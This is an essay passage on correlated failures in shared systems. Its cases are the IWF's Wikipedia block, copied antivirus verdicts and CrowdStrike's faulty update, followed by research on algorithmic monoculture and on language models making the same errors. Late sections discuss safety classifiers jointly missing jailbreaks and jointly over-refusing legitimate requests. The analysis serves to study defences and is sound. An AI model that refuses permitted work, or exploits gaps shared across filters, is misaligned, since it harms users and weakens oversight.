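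The providers' filters worked in two stages, because inspecting every web request would have been too expensive. The first stage picked out all traffic to any server that hosted a listed page. The second sent that traffic through a proxy, an intermediate machine that blocked only requests for the listed pages. Once the list contained two Wikipedia pages, all of a provider's Wikipedia traffic went through its proxies, and millions of people appeared to be connecting from the same few internet addresses. Clayton estimated that 95% of British users appeared to share fewer than a dozen addresses.

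Wikipedia's volunteers control vandalism by barring the internet addresses it comes from. When they barred a proxy because of a few vandals, everyone else using it could no longer edit without an account. They couldn't open one either, because Wikipedia accepted no registrations from barred addresses. British editors reportedly made more than a quarter of all edits to the English Wikipedia (MarkJ, 2008, *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block*). The Internet Watch Foundation had meant to block two pages, but the providers' filters interacted with Wikipedia's own defences and caused a much larger disruption.

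Wikipedia's administrators identified the two addresses in just over three hours, helped by people who remembered a dispute in the United States over the same picture that May. A less prominent site might have waited days or weeks. Customers of the provider Demon had been reporting broken links in the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages since early October 2008. Demon's filtering proxies were adding a piece of data to requests that clashed with one the Archive's software used. Engineers found and fixed the clash on 14 January 2009, the day the technology news site The Register reported the problem.

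The providers used the same list but did not all block the same pages. The IWF had listed the article's address with unusual capitalisation, so readers could still open it at its normal address through at least two providers whose filters were case-sensitive. BT, one of the largest providers, apparently did not apply the entry until Monday. Some providers showed a message that access was forbidden, while others showed a false "not found" error. Many helpdesk staff did not know that their employer filtered anything. These differences let some readers reach the article but made it harder to work out what had happened.

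Wikipedia appealed. The IWF reviewed the picture with the police, who confirmed its assessment, and rejected the appeal on Monday 8 December. The next day its board removed the entry anyway, because the picture had been widely available for decades and the block had drawn more attention to it. McIntyre's *IWF Annual Report* (2009) quotes the foundation's explanation of an "unforeseen technical side-effect". Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban on a Wikipedia* page called the reversal a mistake, since the IWF exists to reduce the availability of such images. People disagree about whether the IWF should have listed the page, but nobody defended the loss of editing.

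The board's decision corrected the list for every provider, but each provider still had to apply the correction. Clayton recorded that Wikipedia remained blocked in some places for a while afterwards.

An entry that every user of a list inherits is best checked before it goes out. *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, a later review by Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor, found that by then a more senior analyst had to confirm any listing in the least serious category, where the IWF had placed the album cover. Macdonald considered the appeals process "insufficiently robust" because the police had the last word, and the IWF accepted the recommendation that a senior legal figure decide final appeals. Under the process in the IWF's *Complaints*, a senior analyst who took no part in the original decision reassesses the content. The IWF can also suspend an entry during an appeal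 if the entry poses a "significant risk", which could have restored editing over that weekend. The IWF's *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice* recommends that providers show a notice naming the IWF and explaining how to appeal.

Local review is harder because a provider's staff cannot lawfully look at suspected CSAM to check the IWF's judgement. They can still check, without viewing the image, how a new entry would affect their network. Light Blue Touchpaper suggested that BT's delay may have been such a precaution, with staff having to approve any entry that would send a very popular site's traffic through the proxies. This check might have caught the part of the error that affected the most people.

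### When antivirus companies copied a verdict

It was public knowledge that the IWF had made the decision about Wikipedia, but antivirus companies could copy one another's decisions without anyone noticing. The website VirusTotal runs an uploaded file through many companies' virus scanners and shows which ones flag it as malicious. It also sends suspicious files to the companies whose scanners missed them, so that those companies can investigate.

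A German computer magazine used the site to test how much companies copied one another. It made one harmless file, asked the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then repeated the test and presented the results to journalists in Moscow in January 2010. According to Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing*, the company created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten, and uploaded all 20 repeatedly over several days. After ten days, other companies were flagging all ten falsely labelled files, with up to 14 companies flagging the same file.

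The figure of 14 companies is a maximum, and it overstates how much the typical company copied. The rival firm ESET, in *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), noted that several companies flagged only one or two of the ten files. One company's online scanner called them "suspicious", which ESET thought defensible as a temporary warning. Kaspersky accepted that some detections probably came from aggressive heuristics, general rules that flag anything resembling known malware. The ten files without a false label could have shown how often that happened, but Kaspersky's account gives no results for them. The experiment therefore shows that verdicts spread quickly, but not how many of the 14 companies copied them.

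Another Russian company, Dr.Web, did a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that it had sent two slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and said openly that they were clean. Seven products flagged them at first, and a week later half of all products did. The first seven may have reacted to the modifications, but the later increase is better evidence of copying because the files had not changed.

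Antivirus companies had a commercial reason to copy each other's detections. Magazines compared their products on collections of hundreds of thousands of files, too many to examine by hand, so testers often labelled a file malicious because several scanners flagged it. A product that correctly passed a harmless file could then lose marks for missing a virus. ESET mentioned one test that counted a file as malicious if at least four scanners flagged it.

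The four-scanner rule works only if the scanners reach their verdicts separately. If each scanner has a 0.01 probability of wrongly flagging a given harmless file, the chance that all four flag it is one in 100 million when they err independently, but one in 100 when three of them copy the fourth. The tester sees four matching verdicts either way and cannot tell whether any were copied.

If companies recorded where each verdict came from, a tester could count an original and three copies as one verdict. Each company would need to record whether it had examined the file itself, applied a general rule or adopted someone else's decision. A company that withdrew a mistaken verdict could then tell the others which of their entries depended on it. AI developers that exchange prompts labelled as harmful could keep the same kind of record.

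ESET's remedy was for each company to validate files before adding a detection. *Cascading false positives*, written jointly by Kaspersky and ESET researchers, said that scanning a file with many products was a useful first step but no substitute for checking it. Sharov went further and said that a company that analysed every file itself would never be fooled in this way. Commenters on the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that no company could analyse the 100,000 or more new samples that arrived each day. They thought it sensible for companies to divide the work and trust one another's findings, as long as each contributed some analysis of its own. Provenance records would help companies divide the work, because they could spend their limited time on influential verdicts that nobody else had confirmed.

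Copied errors can also persist after the original entries are deleted. ESET cited a report that at least two products later flagged a trivial new program, apparently because its author had built it with the same software and settings as Kaspersky's test files. If that explanation is right, some companies had turned the false verdicts into a general rule, which deleting the original ten entries would not have removed.

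### Doctored files and the allegation against Kaspersky

In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two anonymous former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files for more than ten years, most actively between 2009 and 2013. iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, which carries the Reuters report, describes the alleged method. Engineers inserted malicious code into a common, legitimate program file and uploaded the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' products correctly flagged the doctored file, but they also flagged the original if the two looked enough alike. The former employees said that Microsoft was a target partly because many smaller companies followed its verdicts.

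Kaspersky (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said it had run only the one public experiment in 2010 and had been a victim in 2012, when uploads from an unknown party caused its products to flag harmless files. The allegation is based on the two former employees' accounts.

The attacks certainly happened. In March 2013 Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined customers' printer software. Dennis Batchelder, its head of anti-malware research, took about six hours to discover that someone had added malicious code to a copy of the legitimate file. Over the following months his team found thousands of other doctored files. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. An executive at the antivirus company Avast suspected malware writers of similar attacks on its products. Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare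 what they knew, but no one publicly identified the culprit.

Recording the source of a verdict would not have stopped this attack, because companies could examine the doctored file and correctly conclude that it was malicious. Their mistake was to treat the clean original as malicious too. A better protection is to test each new detection on a large collection of known harmless software before releasing it, which Sharov described as part of any good antivirus operation. AVG, another company that received waves of doctored samples, set up special filters for them and improved its detection engine. Security executives told Reuters that by 2015 false alarms had become much less of a problem, partly because companies no longer accepted their competitors' verdicts without checking them.

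### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small files that specify which behaviour to look for, so that it can respond to new attacks without releasing new software.

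On 19 July 2024 one of these files, Channel File 291, contained a rule that compared 21 pieces of information about an event, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program tried to read a twenty-first value past the end of its data, which crashed Windows.

The mismatch had existed since February, and several checks had missed it for related reasons. CrowdStrike's twelve automated test cases used a wildcard in the twenty-first field, which accepts any value, so the program never had to look for one. The rules the company sent to customers in March and April did the same and worked normally. The software that validated new files assumed 21 values would be available. None of the successful tests or releases exercised the case that failed, but they increased CrowdStrike's confidence in the next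 release.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports Microsoft figures showing that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

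CrowdStrike already released new versions of the Falcon software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that these precautions did not cover the small detection files, so customers who had put off the latest software still received Channel File 291 at the same time as everyone else.

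A staged release would have greatly reduced the damage from the same mistake. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a representative 1% of the machines it eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. The company would have had to wait long enough to notice the crashes before sending the file to everyone else, and in July it took 78 minutes to withdraw the file. Waiting also leaves the remaining customers without a new detection for longer, which matters if attackers are already using the technique it is meant to catch.

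CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages. Each file goes first to a small test group and then to successively larger ones, and the company pauses after each stage to check for crashes, false alarms or slow performance. Customers can choose where and when to install the files. The company also corrected the number of inputs, made the program check that a value exists before reading it, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

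Microsoft requires security companies in its partner programme to update Windows machines in successive groups and monitor the effects (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). It is also moving security products out of the kernel, so that a fault in one is less likely to crash the computer, and has developed a way to remotely repair machines that can no longer start.

Staged release is most useful for errors that people notice. If an update to a shared safety classifier blocked many legitimate chemistry questions, the first group of customers would probably see a jump in refusals. But if the update made the classifier miss a particular jailbreak, refusals might fall slightly and nobody would complain. To find such an error before the update reached everyone, the maker would have to test each version against known attacks and new variants of them during the first stage.

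## Shared hiring algorithms and the theory of monoculture

The Wikipedia block and the CrowdStrike crash began with a mistake in something that many organisations used. Researchers studying hiring algorithms have asked whether a shared tool can do harm even when it works as intended. Large employers often buy software that ranks or screens applicants, and many buy it from the same few vendors. One result is that employers can hire worse staff when they all switch to the same, more accurate ranking. Other researchers have studied the applicants whom every employer rejects. The first result depends on a feature of hiring that safety filters lack, but the concern about being rejected everywhere applies to filters almost unchanged.

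### How a better ranking can lead to worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from a vendor. The firms' own rankings contain independent errors, but firms that use the vendor get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure success by the total quality of the people hired.

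Suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. A private list ranks the outstanding candidate first with probability 0.6, and the vendor's list does so with probability 0.8. Either list ranks her last otherwise. If both firms use private lists, one of them hires her unless both lists are wrong, which gives a probability of 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If both use the vendor's list, the probability is 0.80, because both firms pass her over whenever that list is wrong.

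Yet neither firm has a reason to return to its own list. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

| | Rival uses its own list | Rival uses the vendor's list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own list | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Firm uses the vendor's list | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The 0.36, for example, is the average of two cases. If the firm picks first, it hires her with probability 0.6. If it picks second, it hires her only if its own list is right and its rival's is wrong, which has probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The vendor's list gives a better chance in both columns, so both firms adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 0.42 to 0.40. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

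Their theorem says that, however accurate the private lists are, some more accurate common list will produce this outcome if two conditions hold:

- When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the first candidate on a list is still better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The firm that picks second then does better with a fresh list than with the runner-up on its rival's.
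- The firm that picks second does better when its rival used a less accurate list, because the rival is more likely to have left a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with a common list that is no more accurate than a private one. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the common list prefers its own. The proof then improves the common list until that firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, two firms that share the common list each do only as well as a firm that uses its own list against a rival with the common one. By the second condition, this is worse than both using private lists. A slight further improvement leads both firms to adopt the common list, although their total is still lower than with private lists. In the example, the firm becomes indifferent when the common list's accuracy reaches 0.75, but the total doesn't return to its private-list level until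 0.84. Above 0.84, the common list is better for everyone.

The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed errors, welfare is about 4% lower. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a standard way of generating noisy rankings, an independent list has no advantage over an equally accurate common one. With 15 candidates and a different error distribution, the second firm can do better by using its rival's list. The theorem shows that a more accurate common tool can reduce total quality, but not that it usually does.

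### Counting the people whom everyone turns away

An applicant cares more about getting one offer than about the employers' average error rate. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, devised a measure of how often every decision-maker fails the same person. It divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if errors were independent:

H = P(all k decision-makers fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

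where fᵢ is decision-maker i's own failure rate. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of them. If all three in fact reject 2%, then H = 0.02 / 0.001 = 20. A value of 1 is what independence would produce.

The researchers then tested whether sharing parts raises H. Using German credit records and United States census data, they trained several models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from different records drawn from the same population. Sharing the records generally raised H, although the models' ordinary error rates barely changed. The effect did not appear in every test, and it shrank as the training sets grew. In the census data, H was also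 higher for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could overlook people whom every model fails.

Sharing a foundation model, a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. The researchers used the image model CLIP to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected models built on CLIP to fail together more than models trained from scratch, but the models trained from scratch had the highest H. One possible explanation is that these models had seen only the celebrity photographs and learned the same quirks, which CLIP's broader training helped to avoid. Among the models built on CLIP, simple classifiers that left CLIP unchanged failed together more often than fine-tuned versions. In a test with the language model RoBERTa, models also failed together most often when the base model stayed unchanged.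 How developers adapt a shared model may therefore matter as much as whether they use one.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, applied the idea to commercial systems from 2020 to 2022, sold by companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three systems on each of three tasks (recognising facial emotions, spoken commands and the sentiment of a text), using eleven datasets in all. On every dataset, all three systems failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. Independent systems with those error rates would all have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but these three all failed on 12.9%.

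A high ratio may describe very few people, so anyone using H should also report the observed rate of shared failure. Published error rates for two sets of spoken commands, on which the systems were very accurate, give an H of more than 100, although all three systems failed together on only 1% of the recordings in one set and 0.2% in the other. If three systems have the same error rate f, H can be as high as f / f³ = 1 / f², so its maximum rises as errors become rarer.

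Improving individual systems did little to fix the items that every system failed. When one company's system improved, items that both rivals had got wrong made up 27% of those it could have corrected, but on average only 10% of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system for judging the sentiment of Chinese reviews corrected 78 items that all three systems had failed, but its new mistakes created 78 other items that all three failed.

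Systems that share nothing can still fail together on items that are hard. In one set of face images, the systems failed together more often when human annotators disagreed about the emotion shown, but they also failed together on some clear images. To explain the overall pattern by difficulty alone, Toups and colleagues had to assume that about a quarter of the items were roughly 3.5 times harder than average. They could not test whether shared data or models caused these joint failures, because the companies disclosed too little about how they had built their systems.

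Human experts also make the same errors as one another. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped more than those of two AI models. The models' shared errors were concentrated on the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' shared errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. An employer or hospital that replaces people with a shared algorithm therefore isn't necessarily giving up independent judgements, but the errors may affect different people.

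### When exclusion becomes a wrong

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) ask what is wrong with a mistaken rejection. Suppose an employer hires only people with purple shoelaces. The rule is silly and probably makes the employer miss out on good staff, but they argue that it doesn't by itself wrong the people it excludes, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Rejecting someone because of race, however, would be wrong even if it served the employer's interests.

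A person whom one employer rejects for an odd reason can try elsewhere, but a person misjudged by an algorithm that many employers share may lose access to a whole area of life. Exclusion on that scale needs a moral justification. A rule that does not even serve the employers' purposes has none, and a useful rule has some, though perhaps not enough. The seriousness of the wrong depends on how many options the person loses and how much those options matter.

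Having several vendors may not solve the problem, because vendors that train on the same few datasets can reject the same people. Creel and Hellman therefore want to break up the pattern of rejections, for example by adding some randomness to decisions, rather than make each algorithm less arbitrary.

Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, develop this into a standard for the whole system. They borrow the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place through which people must pass to reach many opportunities. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. It can be severe even if it has a legitimate reason, and in their view severity alone can justify intervention.

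They distinguish variety in algorithms' components, criteria, decision processes and deciding organisations from variety in who gets opportunities. In their view, only variety in who gets opportunities is necessary, and the other kinds are valuable insofar as they help to produce it. In one of their thought experiments, a single algorithm rewards 99% of people each year but excludes a different 1% every time, so everyone has further chances even though there is only one decision-maker. Ten vendors whose products all reject the same people would not provide the necessary variety.

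### Hedden and Raghavan's defence of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections to monoculture: that it excludes people, that it distorts their efforts to get ahead, and that it wastes information. Raghavan is also one of the two researchers who proved the hiring theorem.

They reject the objection about exclusion. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and the firms fill every job, ten people will be left without one, whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Under a common ranking, the runner-up at the first firm moves to the top of the list at the next, so one rejection doesn't lead to rejection everywhere. With separate rankings, someone whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job if each firm ranks a different person first.

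Monoculture might still exclude a particular group, such as people of one race. It is more likely to do so than separate algorithms are if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, because separate algorithms might put different groups there. But if no algorithm has such an extreme bias, a common ranking cannot exclude a whole group, while the combined effect of many rankings still could. A common algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, since the outcome depends directly on one ranking.

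Hedden and Raghavan also do not accept that monoculture keeps the same people unemployed year after year. A sensible algorithm would take new qualifications and recent work into account. Firms that rank applicants separately can also keep rejecting the same person, even when every firm's ranking changes.

The second objection is that a common algorithm might give people either too little room to improve their chances or too much. They might have too little because they cannot learn from one rejection and do better at the next firm, or too much because everyone can concentrate on gaming a single test. Hedden and Raghavan find that the effects vary. Separate systems reward people who can send more applications, and an applicant may still choose to game just one firm's test. A common algorithm that averages many assessments would be harder to game than one that relies on a single score.

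Hedden and Raghavan find the information objection more persuasive. Independent assessors make different mistakes, so together they can identify good candidates whom any one of them would miss. In a model by Peng and Garg, a market of firms with independent rankings gets arbitrarily close to hiring only the best candidates as the number of firms grows, if very large errors are rare enough. Hedden and Raghavan reply that real assessors' errors are correlated. Firms that can choose their tools also have a reason to seek information their rivals lack. A generalisation of earlier work shows that firms choosing freely among common and independent rankings achieve at least half the best possible total value from their hires.

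Their strongest reply is that a common algorithm can combine all the separate ones. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent assessments hired the best people. Firms with separate assessments did almost as well, and firms that shared a single assessment did worse. Building the combined algorithm might not be practical, because somebody would have to collect the evidence that every firm now gathers for itself, which may cost more than it is worth.

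Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously a second form of the information objection, which concerns learning over time. An algorithm that always favours the candidates who look best may never gather the data that would show it underrates others. Separate algorithms select different people and so gather more information. In their simulations of repeated hiring, separate systems beat a single common one here too, but a common system that pooled the separate systems' initial information again performed better still overall. Many platforms also reduce the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options.

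### Getting different errors from the same data

Combining assessments improves the decision, but everyone still gets the same answer. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can instead train k models that are each accurate and rarely all wrong about the same case. They call it a conjunctive error when all k models are wrong about a case. If one model errs on a case with probability q, k models trained on independent datasets all err on it with probability qᵏ.

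Training more models on the same data may not help if the data lack the necessary examples. Suppose a qualified group makes up a fraction p of the population and none of its members appears in the training data. All the models may then reject everyone in that group, because nothing in the data distinguishes its members from unqualified people. A training set of n examples omits the group with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the set is large enough to contain one member of a rare group on average, this probability is about 0.37. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 4.6 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the conjunctive error on a particular case to γ requires extra data proportional to log(1/γ).

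When errors come from randomness inside the training process, running it again with fresh random choices can help. The proof uses a property called pointwise replicability: if the random choices stay fixed and only the training sample changes, the model gives the same answer on any particular case with probability at least 1 − ρ. The property makes each run stable across samples, which sounds like the opposite of variety, but different random choices can still lead to different answers on one sample. If q is below one half, then with probability at least 1 − √ρ the developer draws a sample on which k runs all err with probability at most

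(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 0.05, ρ = 0.01 and four runs, this is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and the guarantee holds for at least 90% of samples. But training methods with this property need a lot of data. When there are only a few models, Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each one its own part of the data, unless the developer wants replicability for another reason.

A shared pretrained base is another reason models may fail together. Suppose half of the available base models lead to an error rate of 0.01 on some case and the other half to 0.09, an average of 0.05. Four models built independently on separately chosen bases would all fail with probability 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million. If all four were built on one randomly chosen base, the probability would be (0.01⁴ + 0.09⁴) / 2, or about 33 in a million. Redoing only the fine-tuning would not generally fix a blind spot that comes from the base.

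### What changes when nothing is scarce

The hiring paradox arises because the firms compete for the same person. Once one firm has hired her, the other cannot, so a firm's result depends on which list its rival uses. Safety filters involve no such competition, because one AI developer answering a chemistry question does not prevent the other from answering it.

Suppose the two lists in the example were instead filters, and each developer's private filter wrongly refused 40% of legitimate requests while a common filter wrongly refused 20%. Each developer that adopts the common filter halves its own false alarms, whatever the other does, so the theorem does not show that adopting it leaves them worse off. But the share of legitimate requests that both refuse rises from 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% to 20%. This harms the users whom both developers turn away, and neither developer would see the increase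 in its own error rate. The joint error rate has a different meaning for harmful requests, because an attacker who can switch developers needs only one filter to fail, as the four-developer arithmetic showed.

The best defence of shared hiring algorithms against the charge of exclusion also doesn't apply to safety filters, because it depends on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan assume a fixed number of jobs, and acknowledge that more people could be shut out if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score. In film awards, which they give as a case without scarcity, every jury can honour the same actor, so juries that share a ranking will probably honour fewer people. A safety filter is much like the fixed-score case, because it blocks whatever scores above its threshold and has no quota of requests to answer.

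The measure from Bommasani and colleagues can therefore also be applied to false alarms. Researchers could assemble requests that specialists agree are legitimate, send them to several developers' models and measure the share that all of them refuse. Dividing that share by the product of the models' separate refusal rates would show how much more often they all refuse the same request than chance would predict. It would not show why, since a harmless question about a toxin may trigger filters that have nothing in common. To detect an effect of sharing, the researchers would have to compare developers known to use common parts with developers that don't, on the same requests.

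Creel and Hellman's argument is useful for judging which overlaps matter. A student refused help with one question may lose little, because a textbook has the answer, but a security researcher who depends on AI models for daily work could lose much more if every developer refused. A real risk of misuse would at least give the developers a reason to refuse. A quirk in their common training data would not, and the researcher would gain nothing by changing provider.

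The research on joint error also applies to attacks that classifiers miss. If developers train separate classifiers on the same shared collection of jailbreaks, the classifiers can inherit the same gaps, which retraining will not generally close. Keeping some attack data separate would make the developers' filters more varied but give each developer fewer examples to train on.

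## How often language models fail together

The example with four developers treated separately built filters as independent. If such filters already tend to miss the same attacks, the benefit of variety is smaller than the example implies, so developers would give up less by sharing. Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, on the assumption that the two were unlikely to contain the same mistake.

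### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs the programs side by side and uses the majority answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment.

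Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to about 126 such cases. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence.

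One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine also failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been less than one case.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, since an earlier project had cleaned up the specification. Students wrote these short programs for a single task, so the factor of ten may not hold elsewhere. The researchers concluded that calculations assuming independence could overstate the reliability of using several versions, but not that the approach was useless.

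People who never communicate can still find the same things difficult. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out a model of this effect that goes back to the statisticians Eckhardt and Lee. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that two systems fail on input x. Even if their failures are independent on each particular input, the overall probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = E[a(X)] × E[b(X)] + Cov(a(X), b(X)).

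The covariance is positive when inputs hard for one system also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognise and 10% are hard, and each of two filters misses 1% of the easy ones and 41% of the hard ones. Each filter then misses 5% overall. Both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 1.7% of requests, almost seven times the 0.25% that independence would give. In the earlier formula for two layers, this corresponds to ρ = 0.30, even though the filters share no components.

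### The experiment repeated with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write software. The study combined five agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which made one attempt. Of the programs produced, 48 passed 200 test cases and were then run on a million more.

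Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. The ratio of 3.7 is lower than the one in 1986, but the agents' programs also had different individual failure rates, so the comparison does not show that AI systems are more varied than students. Changing the supplier often did not change which cases a program failed on. Among pairs of programs from different agents in which both failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same cases.

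Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures occurred where the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all, and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting removed unusual errors but not common ones, so groups in which two programs contained the common mistake could still fail on as many as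 419 cases.

A broader test suggests that mixing models only partly reduces shared failures. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the reliability gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The figure fell below 30% when all three programs came from the same model.

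### When models choose the same wrong answer

The written specification for a programming task may mislead everyone who works from it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions, using results from two public leaderboards. Helm's has 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's has 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the paper counts how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

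When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two Helm models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

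The researchers then estimated how much each feature of a pair of models contributed to their agreement. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 8. Two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 5 points more than two average models. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, while the same increase in both models' accuracy added more than 13. Accurate models may agree more because the questions they still get wrong have an especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to the truth.

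Other studies also find that using models from different providers or families does little to reduce shared errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an average error correlation on hard questions of 0.40 between models from the same provider and 0.38 between models from different providers. The gap was larger on a mix of easier tests, with correlations of 0.53 for the same provider and 0.46 for different ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 between small models' errors in estimating quantities, and the errors were not distinguishably more alike within a model family than across families.

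### Why 60% agreement is not a joint failure rate

The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and it doesn't measure how many such questions there were. Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 40 questions and give the same wrong answer on 24 of them. If they are wrong on exactly the same 200 questions, they give the same wrong answer on 120. Agreement is 60% in both cases, but both models fail together five times as often in the second.

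A filter that only decides whether to block a request can be wrong about it in only one way. If two such filters both miss an attack, they have made the same mistake, so they agree 100% of the time when both err, even if they are independent. Kim and colleagues' result therefore doesn't justify putting 0.6 into the formula for two layers, because the formula requires the rate at which both filters err on the same request.

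*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures joint failure and error agreement separately. Joint failure is the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is, and error agreement is the probability that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For two filters that each miss 5% of attacks, joint failure is 2.6% if their misses are independent and 45% if their misses are correlated at ρ = 0.6, while error agreement is 100% in both cases.

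Another measure does fit filters. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a statistic called error consistency. It compares c, the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, with e, the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

k = (c − e) / (1 − e).

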